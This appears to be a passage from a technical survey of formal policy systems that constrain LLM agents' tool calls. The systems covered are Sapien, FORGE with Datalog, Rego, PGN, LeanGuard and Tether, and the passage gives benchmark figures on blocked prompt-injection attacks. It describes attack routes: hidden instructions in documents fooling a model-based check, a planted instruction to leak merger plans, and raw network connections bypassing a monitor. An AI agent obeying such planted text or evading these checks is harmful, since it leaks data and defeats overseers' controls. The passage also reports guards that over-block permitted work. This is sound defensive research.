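Once the page arrives, Sapien passes its text to the policy generator, which writes the rest of the policy. This exposes the generator to outside text, but only from a source that the user told the agent to follow. Anyone who can edit the page can make the policy permit harmful actions by adding them to the list.

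Other conditions are hard to check with code. If the user asks the agent to email Alice a summary of a document, Python can confirm the recipient but not whether the text is a fair summary. For this, a policy can call `verify_with_ai`, which asks a language model a yes-or-no question. The model receives only the texts it needs to compare, here the document and the draft email. A hidden instruction in the document could cause it to answer "yes" wrongly, but even then the agent could send only that one email, and only to Alice.

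### Utility and security in the Sapien tests

Tiffany and colleagues used the benchmarks AgentDojo, which has 97 short tasks, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer ones and more than 600 tools. They ran four models from 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5), using the same model as agent and policy generator. Because of the cost, only Gemini 3.8 Flash did all the Toolathlon tasks, while the other models did 20. For comparison, the researchers tested an allowlist, in which a model chooses the permitted tools for each task but sets no limits on their order or arguments.

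On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without. The failures often came from wrong guesses about data that the generator couldn't see. In one case, the policy required "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

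For the security test, the researchers assumed that an attacker controlled the agent and could make it propose any call. They also assumed that every `verify_with_ai` question got the answer "yes", and that a hole filled from text the attacker controlled permitted everything. They then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal.

| Test | Attacks blocked by allowlist | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
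|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks on each model | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks on each model | 23–35% | 63–85% |
| Toolathlon, all 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 65% |

The allowlist did much worse on Toolathlon because the researchers chose attacks there that used tools the task already needed. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on meaning, such as false content in a file that the agent was supposed to write. Another 16% on Toolathlon succeeded because the generated policy was looser than necessary, such as one that fixed the folder for a new file but not the file's name.

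These figures are less certain than a proof. An attack clearly fails if it needs a tool that the policy never allows. For harder cases, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash search for a way to carry out the attack without violating the policy, and judged the remaining cases by hand. A permitted attack that both the model and the researchers missed would count as blocked.

Sapien also slows agents down. On the full Toolathlon set, generating a policy took 148 seconds on average, and a whole task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without any policy. On AgentDojo, tasks took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 without a policy. Ordinary checks took less than a millisecond. On the longer tasks that agents completed both with and without Sapien, they needed 20% fewer steps with it, so the policy also seemed to work as a plan.

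On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 refusals. The blocked action there was usually the one the task required, such as changing a payment, so the agent had no other way to finish.

### Unforeseen tools, tasks and customers

Agent-C permits whatever its rules don't mention. Suppose the retailer adds a tool called `issue_store_credit`. The rule on refunds doesn't apply to it, so the agent can issue credit without an identity check until someone writes a rule that covers the new tool. Sapien would deny the tool unless the policy generator classified it as necessary for the current request.

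The advantage shifts to Agent-C when a familiar task requires an unexpected step. If the order database is down and the agent searches old emails for the order instead, Agent-C allows the search as long as no rule forbids it. Sapien blocks the search if the generator didn't allow for it. Agent-C also lets an agent take on a new kind of task without a new policy, but only the existing rules will constrain the agent.

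Sapien has a more basic limitation for a customer-service agent. Tiffany and colleagues state that it doesn't check whether a request is legitimate. If Ben asks for a $5,000 refund, the generator will try to write a policy that permits one. Sapien keeps an agent to its user's request, but the retailer's six rules also limit what users may request, so the retailer would still need fixed rules in Cedar, Dogwood or Agent-C. A call would have to pass both those rules and Sapien's policy.

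### What a guard judged by a model changes

A model that judges every call against a whole policy tends to block too much. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, compared such a judge with ContrAgent, their system for compiling temporal rules into automata. They used 280 customer-service tasks with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time |
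|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Compiled rules | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as the compiled rules but let the agent do only a quarter of its permitted work. The benchmark favours compiled rules because it supplies each procedure in a structured form that converts easily into formulas. Two of the three researchers also work for the company whose software ContrAgent grew out of.

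Language models are particularly weak at judging order. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) found in experiments that models became less accurate at deciding whether a trace met a temporal rule as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. Sapien avoids this problem by checking order with the automaton and using a model only to judge the content of particular texts.

A model can answer even a narrow question differently on different days, so Sapien may block an email on Monday and allow the same email on Tuesday, and replaying a recorded run may not reproduce the original decision. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, results from methods that relied on a model's judgement varied by two to four percentage points between repeated trials, compared with at most 0.4 for compiled rules. Agent-C's verdicts are also repeatable, except when the solver runs out of time.

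A model's judgement also can't be translated into a formula for a solver. An analyst can work around this by assuming that the guard always answers "yes", as Tiffany and colleagues did in their security test. If the rest of the policy still rules out an attack, the guard's mistakes can't allow it. But the rest of a Sapien policy can contain any Python function, so no program can always determine what it permits, even without a model.

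Agent-C's rules are logical formulas, so a developer could use the solver to check their consequences before deployment, such as whether any compliant trace contains a refund. The solver might not reach an answer, and Kamath and colleagues don't report trying this. Either way, the retailer could have a person review the specification once before using it. Sapien, by contrast, writes a new policy for each request and enforces it without human review.

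## Datalog: rules that follow data through any number of steps

Rule 6 forbids the agent to send anything derived from a confidential file outside the company, no matter how many times the data has been copied. Datalog, a database query language from the 1970s, can cover chains of copies of any length because its rules can refer to themselves.

Suppose the agent summarises a confidential payroll file, pastes the summary into a report, turns the report into slides and saves the slides as a handout. It then tries to email the handout to a supplier. In Datalog, the record of these events is a list of facts:

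```
confidential("payroll").
copied("payroll", "summary").
copied("summary", "report").
copied("report", "slides").
copied("slides", "handout").
send_outside("email1", "handout").
```

Here are rules for one, two and three copying steps. The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and":

```
deny(a) :- send_outside(a, d), confidential(f), copied(f, d).
deny(a) :- send_outside(a, d), confidential(f),
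           copied(f, x), copied(x, d).
deny(a) :- send_outside(a, d), confidential(f),
           copied(f, x), copied(x, y), copied(y, d).
```

The first rule would stop an email containing the summary, the second rule an email containing the report, and the third rule an email containing the slides. None of them would stop an email containing the handout, which is four steps from the payroll file. A fourth rule would, but the agent could then save the handout under a new name and email that copy. Rewording the rules doesn't help, because first-order logic without recursion provably cannot express "any number of steps".

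### Facts, rules and fixed points

With recursion, rule 6 takes three lines:

```
derived(d) :- confidential(d).
derived(d) :- copied(s, d), derived(s).
deny(a)    :- send_outside(a, d), derived(d).
```

The first line marks every confidential file as derived. The second is recursive and marks any copy of a derived document as derived too. The third blocks any email that would send a derived document outside the company.

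To evaluate the policy, a Datalog engine applies every rule to the facts it has, adds whatever follows, and repeats:

| Round | New fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | derived("payroll") |
| 2 | derived("summary") |
| 3 | derived("report") |
| 4 | derived("slides") |
| 5 | derived("handout") |
| 6 | deny("email1") |
| 7 | none |

The engine stops after round 7 because it has reached a fixed point, where applying the rules again changes nothing. *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (2019) describes this method and the version that real engines use, which repeats less work.

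The process always ends. The rules never create new names, so only a finite number of facts can follow from the log, and the engine never removes one. The process ends even if someone pastes part of the slides back into the summary, because the engine finds that the summary is already on its list. Cedar's groups cannot record such a loop.

For a fixed policy, the running time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. *On relating CTL to Datalog* notes that running time can grow exponentially with the size of the policy, but a policy is usually far shorter than the log.

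Exceptions need negation. Suppose a manager can clear a redacted document for release:

```
derived(d) :- copied(s, d), derived(s), not cleared(d).
```

If the manager clears the slides, neither the slides nor the handout counts as derived. This works because the engine has the list of documents the manager has cleared before it applies the rule. It would fail if someone added a rule that a document is cleared whenever it is *not* derived. The summary could then be either derived and not cleared or cleared and not derived, and both answers would be consistent with the rules.

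Stratified negation prevents this by sorting the predicates into layers and computing each layer fully before any rule can use "not" on its predicates. No predicate can then depend on its own negation. *Extended Magic for Negation* (2019) notes that negation has no universally accepted meaning without this restriction.

### Rego's substitute for recursion

Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine, grew out of Datalog but does not allow recursive rules. Rego extends Datalog to nested documents such as JSON, as Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* describes. A Rego policy can refer directly to a field inside a tool call, define functions, and collect values into a list to count them.

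The Rego compiler rejects any rule that refers to itself, directly or through other rules, to guarantee that evaluation terminates, according to Open Policy Agent's *rego_recursion_error*. Plain Datalog always terminates, even with recursion, but Rego rules can build new strings and objects, so a recursive rule could keep producing new values forever. *Policy as Code, Policy as Type* (Fuchs, 2025) describes Rego as close to a general-purpose programming language that its designers deliberately weakened so that it always gives an answer.

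One workaround is to write out a fixed number of steps, as in the three rules above. Styra, the company that developed Rego, does this in one of its examples and then suggests alternatives. The simplest is a built-in function that finds everything reachable in a network of links:

```
derived := graph.reachable(copies, confidential)

deny if input.document in derived
```

Here `copies` lists the copies made from each document, and `confidential` is the set of confidential files. The caller has to supply both.

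According to Open Policy Agent's *Graphs*, this function can replace a common class of recursive rules, but not every recursive rule. Suppose a document is secret only if it combines two secret halves, each of which may itself be a combination. In Datalog this is `secret(d) :- merged(x, y, d), secret(x), secret(y)`. Reachability alone can't determine whether the document is secret, because the answer depends on both halves rather than on a single path.

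Rego's ban on recursion also weakens Cutler and colleagues' argument that Rego is hard to analyse, because the proof that no algorithm can compare every pair of plain Datalog programs depends on recursion. Rego policies are still hard to compare for other reasons, including negation and functions.

### FORGE's graph of events

The retailer's log of copies covers files, but an agent also moves information through messages and tool results. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that applies Datalog policies to all of these. FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph. An arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second.

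When a model writes a message, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the model's input. It also links each tool call to its result and each message between agents to what the receiving agent does next. A single time-ordered log would not separate agents that work at the same time. If one agent reads a confidential file at 10:00 and another sends an email at 10:05, FORGE connects the two events only if information could have passed between the agents.

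In this graph, rule 6 becomes:

```
has_secret(e) :- sensitive_input(e).
has_secret(e) :- depends_on(e, f), has_secret(f).
deny(a)       :- external_send(a), has_secret(a).
```

The retailer would still have to make sure the graph connects saving a file to reading it later. Otherwise, one agent could save a summary in one session and another could email it the next day, with no recorded link to the payroll file.

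When an agent proposes a call, FORGE holds it and finds the message that led to it. FORGE waits until the policy engine has received every event the call depends on, then adds facts about the call's arguments and the caller's identity. The engine computes everything that follows from the policy. If `deny` follows, FORGE blocks the call and tells the agent why. If only `allow` follows, the call goes ahead, and if neither does, a default applies.

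A policy can also check where in the graph a required step happened. Palumbo and colleagues connected FORGE to a coding agent in VS Code Copilot Chat and required a security scan of every edit before the agent published its code. A scan covers an edit only if it depends on that edit, so the agent can't satisfy the policy by scanning first and editing afterwards. In their example, the agent wrote code that would let an attacker tamper with a database, and FORGE blocked the agent from publishing it. The agent then ran the scan, which found the flaw, and fixed the code.

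The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through FORGE and the recorded facts are accurate. An agent that opens a raw network connection can bypass the check. FORGE also has no operators for time windows, so rule 2 would need explicit timestamp comparisons. Palumbo and colleagues suggest adding operators like those of MFOTL.

### What software can check about a Datalog policy

Palumbo and colleagues chose Datalog because it can express chains of influence and approval, and because its rules can always be evaluated in polynomial time. They also value it because a program can analyze a policy before deployment, looking for contradictions between `allow` and `deny` rules, redundant rules, and the conditions under which the policy blocks a sensitive action.

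These checks are incomplete for recursive policies. Barceló, Romero and Vardi note that no algorithm can always determine whether one Datalog program's results are contained in another's. The retailer therefore has no general way to check whether a new recursive version of rule 6 blocks everything the old one did.

The narrower question of whether a recursive program stays within the limits of a non-recursive one is decidable. For instance, software could confirm that a recursive policy without negation blocks only emails that leave the company. In the worst case, though, the time this takes grows doubly exponentially, so even a modest policy could take too long to check.

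### FORGE in tests

In one test, Palumbo and colleagues used τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark from the Agent-C study, and translated its written airline and retail rules into Datalog. They ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times each. The agents always had the written rules in their prompt, and FORGE enforced the Datalog version in half of the trials.

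| Tasks | Measure | Prompt only | Prompt and FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Success in a single attempt | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline | Success in all four attempts | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail | Success in a single attempt | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Retail | Success in all four attempts | 71.9% | 74.6% |

Blocking calls can raise the success rate because the agent learns what it did wrong and tries again. FORGE blocked 246 calls in 199 of the 1,968 trials, and the agent still completed the task in 160 of those 199. On airline tasks where FORGE blocked no calls, the success rate was 84.8% both with and without it, so the gain seems to come from the blocked calls. GPT-5.2 gained the most, rising from 63.0% to 77.5% on airline tasks, while Gemini did slightly worse with FORGE on both sets of tasks.

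An agent can break the rules and still succeed on this benchmark. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up product information before identifying the customer, and 13 of those trials still got full marks. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that compliance rose from 48% to 93% with PCAS, a monitor of similar design that uses a Datalog-based language.

FORGE added little delay. The average airline trial took 70.7 seconds with it and 67.1 without, and retail trials took about the same time either way. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side.

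Another test used MALADE, a system in which five kinds of agent investigate the side effects of drugs. The policy lets one kind of agent query a US government database only after a supervisor approves, and each new session of that agent needs its own approval. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. FORGE lengthened the average trial from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because the agents had to ask for approval and try again.

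A smaller experiment tested FORGE against a planted instruction to email secret merger plans to an outsider. GPT-4.1-mini obeyed the instruction in all five trials when the only safeguard was a rule in its prompt. The attack never succeeded under any of three FORGE configurations, and the model still completed its ordinary task every time. With FORGE, the average time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds. Five trials of one attack on a small model are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed in general.

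Palumbo and colleagues wrote these policies by hand, and automatic translation was less reliable. They had a language model translate the airline rules five times, revising each version until its decisions matched those of a judge model in every recorded case. In new trials, the five versions succeeded between 67% and 100% of the time. The worst one refused every cancellation in one task because it required an approved reason even where the airline's rules did not. The recordings contained no cancellation that the policy should have allowed, so checking against them did not reveal the mistake.

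### Labels that travel with the data

A system can also track copied data without recursive rules by attaching a label to each file or record. When the agent copies data from the payroll file into a summary, the system labels the summary "confidential" too, and it does the same at every later step. When the agent tries to email the handout, the policy only needs a rule that checks the handout's label. This rule is stateless, so Cedar can express and analyse it.

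With labels, the system doesn't have to keep or search the whole history. The program that passes the labels on still performs the recursion, one step each time data is copied. The policy's analyser can't check that program, though Tether, a system covered in the next section, combines labels with proofs in Lean.

Labels also record less than a log does. Suppose the retailer classifies a file as confidential a week after an employee copied it. The existing copies have no label, so someone has to find and mark them. With Datalog, someone only has to add the fact `confidential("forecast")`, and the engine works out the status of every copy from the log. A simple label couldn't enforce the scanning rule for published code either, because that rule depends on which edits each scan covered.

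### Policies over database queries

Inside a database, software can track influence much more precisely, because each result comes from particular rows, called its provenance. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) uses provenance to limit how an agent may combine data, even when the agent is allowed to read all of it.

Suppose the retailer's agent asks for average spending in each postcode. If only one customer lives in a postcode, the "average" reveals what that customer spends. A policy in Summers's language, PGN, can remove such results:

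```
SOURCE Customers
CONSTRAINT NOT UNIQUE Customers.id
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

The policy applies to any query that reads the customer table, and it removes each result that comes from only one customer. Other policies can require that every expense an agent records comes from a real receipt, or that a tax deduction for a meal is at most half its cost.

Policies must not depend on how the database happens to run a query. Suppose row *t* matches rows *s₁* and *s₂*, and the query adds up their values. The database may join the rows first or add up the *s* values first:

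*t* · *s₁* + *t* · *s₂*  or  *t* · (*s₁* + *s₂*)

The two expressions are equivalent, but the first mentions four rows and the second three, so a policy that counted rows would give different answers for them. PGN policies therefore use only the list of combinations, here (*t*, *s₁*) and (*t*, *s₂*), which is the same for both expressions.

Recording full provenance is slow; in the tests, one existing method slowed some queries by 2,000% to 75,000%. Summers's program, Passant, instead adds the policy's calculation to the query. For the postcode query, it adds a column that counts the customers behind each average, drops the rows with a count of one, and then removes the column. On a standard set of database queries, this added almost no time except in one case, where Passant had to convert a subquery into a slower form.

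PGN covers one query at a time and excludes recursion and negation. Summers leaves both to future work, along with policies for multi-step agent runs. If the agent saves a result in a new table and queries that table later, the second query's provenance goes back only to that table. To enforce rule 6, the retailer would have to store a confidentiality label with each saved row. Once the agent's model reads a result, the database's provenance can't show which parts of the model's next message depend on it.

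### When a model has read the file

FORGE links each message to all of the model's input, because there is no reliable record of which parts the model used. This is safe but causes false alarms. If a support agent reads a confidential guide to refunds at the start of a conversation, the strict version of rule 6 blocks every later email to the customer, even one that says only "your refund has arrived".

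Palumbo and colleagues measured the cost of this caution on AgentDojo, the collection of agent security tests. They used GPT-4o, an older model, and ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times each. One policy came from FIDES, a system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and as confidential or not. It blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. Their own policy instead checks where the important arguments of each call came from. The table shows the results when the system also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

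| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks scored as successful | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 seconds |
| Model-chosen list of tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.4 seconds |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.2 seconds |
| Origin of arguments | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.7 seconds |

Both FORGE policies stopped nearly all attacks, but the one that checks arguments preserved almost twice as much useful work as the other. AgentDojo counts some attempts as successful even though FORGE blocked them. Without these, the last two attack success rates fall to 0.3% and 0.2%. In the remaining cases, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE does not check.

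The argument policy lets an agent that has read untrusted text send an email only if the user asked for that kind of action and the address came from the user or the company's own records. If the user says "delete the largest file", the policy finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. After the deletion, another file becomes the largest, so another rule blocks the call if a different file was largest in any listing the agent has seen.

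These exceptions work against attacks that send data to the wrong place, but they don't handle rule 6. If a user asks the agent to email a supplier, the agent could include payroll figures that the supplier shouldn't receive, even though the address is legitimate.

A policy can check the content directly, but it then relies on a model's judgement. Palumbo and colleagues split the personal assistant of a user, Alex, into separate agents for Alex's private life, manager, project colleagues and clients. When the manager's agent asked whether Alex was free, the private agent's first reply mentioned medical appointments and stress. FORGE applied a Datalog rule that used a language model to check whether the reply gave reasons for Alex's absences, and blocked it. The private agent then rewrote the reply without access to the original records, so it could only remove information. The new reply gave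 only the free and busy times. The checking model could still miss a cleverly worded detail.

Other designs keep risky text away from the model that decides what to do. Palumbo and colleagues describe FIDES, which can hide selected tool results from the agent, and CaMeL, which plans before handling the data.

A policy can also account for a classifier's uncertainty about whether text is sensitive. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an outgoing request depends on two messages, with a 45% and a 25% chance of containing protected information according to a classifier. If the cut-off is 50% for each message, both count as harmless and the request goes out. But the chance that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 45% + 25% = 70%, so a 50% limit on the combined risk would block the request.

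The researchers use this worst case because a classifier's errors may be related. If the errors were independent, the combined risk would be about 59%. If the second message were sensitive only when the first was, the risk would be 45%, and blocking the request would be a false alarm. For long chains of events, the exact worst case takes too long to compute, so the method uses an estimate that is never too low. In the researchers' tests on agents that use tools and command lines, the method balanced security and useful work better than earlier methods.

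The calculation assumes that attackers cannot make the classifier fail more often. That is reasonable for text from the retailer's own staff, but harder to defend for a web page or email that an attacker wrote.

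## Policies written in Lean: proof in place of automatic analysis

No algorithm can compare every pair of recursive Datalog policies, but a person or a language model may still find a proof about a particular pair. Lean, the programming language Cedar's developers used to verify their tools, is also a proof assistant, a program that checks such proofs step by step. A policy written in Lean can use any calculation, including sums and recursion, and its author can state almost any property of it as a theorem. The theorem then needs a proof, which Lean's automatic tools may not find. A small part of Lean called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof, regardless of who wrote it.

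*LeanLTL* (Vin, Miller and Fremont, 2025) presents a Lean library for temporal logic. Earlier extensions of temporal logic mostly excluded kinds of arithmetic that no algorithm can fully handle. The library can include them because users can supply a proof where the algorithms fail. In one of its examples, a number starts at 5 and each later value is the square of the one before. The theorem, proved in four lines of Lean, says that the number never falls below 5. Induction proves this, which checking individual steps could not do. The first value is 5, and the square of any number that is at least 5 is also at least 5.

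Two systems from November 2026 apply Lean to agents. LeanGuard checks ordinary tool calls, while Tether tracks data as a coding agent runs shell commands.

### LeanGuard's rules

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) builds policies from predicates, which are ordinary Lean functions. A predicate can depend on the proposed call, facts from the company's systems and the history of earlier events. For example, one predicate in the paper's retail policy checks that an order belongs to the customer the agent has authenticated.

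The operators ONCE and SINCE work much as they do in MFOTL, and PREVIOUS refers to the event just before. Each can have a time window, and also a scope that limits the history to events that share a user, a conversation or a resource.

Besides permits and forbids, which work much as in Cedar, a policy can contain requirements, which add conditions that must also hold. In simplified notation, rule 2 needs a permit and a requirement:

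```
permit       issue_refund
requirement  issue_refund:
  within the same customer:
    ONCE[0, 15 minutes] identity_check passed
```

When the agent proposes Ben's refund at 10:09, the history contains Ana's identity check and refund. The scope removes both, which leaves no event for ONCE to match, so LeanGuard denies the call. The scope serves the same purpose as the variable *c* in the MFOTL formula. The stricter version of rule 2, about the customer's latest check, replaces the last line with "no failed check SINCE[0, 15 minutes] a passed check".

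Rule 3, the daily cap, needs no special operator, because a Lean function can add up the refunds in the history. LeanGuard records each approved call before the tool runs, and later adds whether it succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome. The sum can therefore include refunds still in progress and leave out those that failed. In Dogwood, a sum over requests also counts failed refunds, and a sum over responses misses simultaneous ones.

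LeanGuard always denies a call when data is missing, even if the rule contains a "not" or an "or" that would otherwise make the condition true. Cedar, in contrast, skips a forbid rule that raises an error.

### The admission formula and its theorem

LeanGuard combines the rules that apply to a call as follows:

```
allow =  at least one permit holds
     and every requirement holds
     and no forbid holds
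     and no rule raises an error
```

LeanGuard allows Ana's $80 refund at 10:05 because the permit holds, her check is five minutes old, no forbid applies and no data is missing. Ben's refund fails on the second line.

Sankar and colleagues proved that the program that evaluates this formula is correct for every policy and every history. They wrote a separate definition of the right answer with LeanLTL and proved that the program always matches it. LeanLTL's operators refer only to the future, so the definition uses the history in reverse order, with the newest event first. PREVIOUS becomes "next", ONCE becomes "eventually" and SINCE becomes "until". The researchers added the time windows and scopes themselves. If the evaluator had a mistake, such as overlooking the newest event when it computes SINCE, its result would differ from the definition on some history and the proof would fail.

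Lean checks these proofs once, when a developer builds the policy. After that, LeanGuard only runs the compiled evaluator. Rashie and Rashi (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, propose a different design for financial agents, in which Lean must prove that each proposed action satisfies the policy. They claim this takes microseconds, but the supporting figure comes from tests of Cedar's Lean model. Those tests measured how fast a program ran, not how fast Lean proved theorems.

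### Tests on customer-service tasks

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Their 45 rules for 43 tools, written in 583 lines of Lean, cover the parts of the benchmark's written policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them.

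In one set of runs, LeanGuard sent the agent only a notice that a call had not gone through. In another, the notice also included the name of the rule that failed and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

| Measure | No guard | LeanGuard, denial only | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

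The zeros follow from the design, since LeanGuard executes only calls that the policy allows. The figure of 33 is a minimum because the researchers found these calls by replaying the unguarded runs, and a replay can't show whether a customer had agreed to a change. In the guarded runs, LeanGuard stopped 338 attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation.

The fall in task success was statistically significant when denials came without feedback, but not when they came with it. Agents given feedback later met the missing requirement and completed 48 of the denied actions, compared with 34 for agents without feedback. The remaining loss came from retail tasks, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% with feedback, while it rose by about 2.5 percentage points on the other two sets of tasks. The retail policy's rule against modifying an order twice is stricter than the benchmark's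 own. Across both sets of guarded runs, 158 calls broke that rule, which may explain part of the loss.

### Why most ordinary work stopped in the security tests

The researchers also used DTap, a collection of tests in which attackers give an agent malicious instructions directly or plant them in data it reads. Their policy for these tests requires an explicit grant for every effect of a call, such as reading a particular record. Sensitive changes also need a fresh confirmation, and some need a second party's review of the content. In the tests, the agents had grants only to read public data and the customer's own records, so LeanGuard blocked every booking, trade and email.

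| Measure | No guard | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Planted attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

These rates leave out 1,336 unguarded and 1,832 guarded runs that the benchmark could not score.

Agents failed 1,918 ordinary tasks with LeanGuard that they completed without it. In 992 of these, all medical, LeanGuard had denied the patient's registration. In another 810, the first problem arose when the agent tried to change something without a grant or approval. Most of these failures therefore come from the choice of grants rather than the policy language.

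The same choice accounts for much of the protection. In the travel, finance and legal tests, successful direct attacks fell to zero, but so did completed ordinary tasks. Blocking every change would have had the same effect without any temporal logic or proofs. The telecom results are more encouraging. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while agents still completed about 75% of ordinary tasks. But those tasks rarely require changes, so LeanGuard rarely had to separate legitimate changes from malicious ones. A test with realistic permissions to make changes would be more informative.

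The 289 attacks that still succeeded involved no call that changed data. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false bill amount, and LeanGuard doesn't check replies.

### Repairs that come with a proof

Because the policies are Lean programs, Lean can also search for a corrected version of a denied call. Suppose refunds so far today total $4,700 and the agent proposes another $500. A refund of $300 would satisfy rule 3. The search tries up to 32 candidates in order of preference. It returns one only with a proof that the policy allows the corrected call and that the edit meets a second condition, which developers write to define which edits preserve the user's intent. Here, that condition would have to permit a smaller refund.

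Sankar and colleagues ran this search on 1,613 denials from the customer-service tests. In 252 of them, the problem was the value of an argument, which an edit might fix. The others needed a different tool, an earlier step, the customer's approval or no call at all. The search found a proved repair for 88 of the 252, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the order's original payment method, and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

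The search was done after the runs, so no agent received a repair. In 22 cases the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests many of the repairs were what the task needed, although the agents that corrected themselves may have been doing better overall. The proof can't show that a customer who asked for a gift card will accept a refund to a credit card.

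### Tether's labels

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean for a policy language about data flow. Tether runs each shell command in a temporary layer over the file system and infers from the operating system's records what the command read, wrote and tried to send. It keeps the changes only if the policy allows all these actions.

Every file and network address has a label, and so does the agent's context, meaning everything the model has read so far. In the simplest case the labels form a single scale, such as Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. Each action updates them. Leaving aside the separate labels for folders, the main updates are:

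| Action | Effect on labels |
|---|---|
| read file *f* | the context gets the higher of its own label and *f*'s |
| write to file *f* | *f* gets the higher of its own label and the context's |
| copy *f* to *g* | *g* gets *f*'s label |
| join *f* and *g* into *h* | *h* gets the higher of the two labels |
| upload *f* | none, but the policy can check *f*'s label first |

With these updates, rule 6, on confidential files, takes one rule for uploads:

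```
rule keep_inside : on uploadNet(src, dest)
  if (Taint ⊔ σ[src, content]) ⊑ Public
     ∨ dest ∈ CompanyHosts
  then allow else deny "confidential data"
```

`Taint` is the context's label and `σ[src, content]` is the file's. The symbol `⊔` gives the higher of the two labels, `⊑` means "no higher than", and `∨` means "or". A similar rule would cover data that the agent sends straight from its context.

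If the payroll file is Sensitive, so is every copy of it, and the rule blocks the agent from uploading any of them to a supplier. Copying doesn't change the label of the agent's context, so the agent can still upload a public price list. But if the agent reads the payroll file, its context becomes Sensitive and the rule blocks the price list too, as FORGE would.

A Tether policy can also use the keyword `require` to include another policy. Sistla and colleagues proved that no other rule can override a denial by a required policy. If the retailer put `keep_inside` in a required policy, a colleague couldn't accidentally weaken it later by adding an exception elsewhere.

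### Proving a property of every trace

Tether's users can ask whether any sequence of allowed actions, of any length, leads to a state they want to rule out. One such state is a context that contains Secret data. The policy in the researchers' experiments denies reading from any file or network address with the label Secret. A proof that the context never becomes Secret uses induction, like the proof about squares:

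1. At the start, the context's label is at most Sensitive.
2. Only two actions can raise it: reading from a file and receiving data from the network.
3. The policy allows these actions only if the source's label is at most Sensitive.
4. The higher of two labels that are both at most Sensitive is itself at most Sensitive.

Therefore, no allowed action can change the context's label from a safe one to Secret, so the context never becomes Secret. Sistla and colleagues proved seven such properties for their 24-rule policy. Another is that Secret data never reaches a host outside the local network.

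A language model writes either a proof that the bad state is unreachable or a sequence of actions that reaches it, and Lean checks the result. Nobody has to trust the model, because Lean's kernel rejects faulty proofs. If the model finds neither within its budget, it remains unknown whether the bad state can be reached.

The same approach could answer the question about rule 2 that Dogwood's translation into Cedar hides. Suppose the retailer shortens the window from 15 minutes to 10 in LeanGuard. The theorem to prove is that, for every history, the old version allows every refund that the new one allows. This holds because the new version requires a passed check at most 10 minutes old, and such a check is also at most 15 minutes old. For the two versions that differ on failed checks, Lean could confirm that the stricter one never allows a refund the other forbids, and that the two give different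 results when a pass is followed by a failure.

### What the proofs assume

LeanGuard's theorem guarantees that the engine applies the written policy correctly. The theorem still holds if someone types $5,000 instead of $500 in the policy. Tests on customer-service tasks illustrate such gaps between the written policy and the intended one. A language model read the runs and looked for calls that broke the benchmark's prose policy. It flagged 9.7% of the runs without a guard and 6.5% of those with LeanGuard and feedback, although the Lean policy had allowed every call in the guarded runs.

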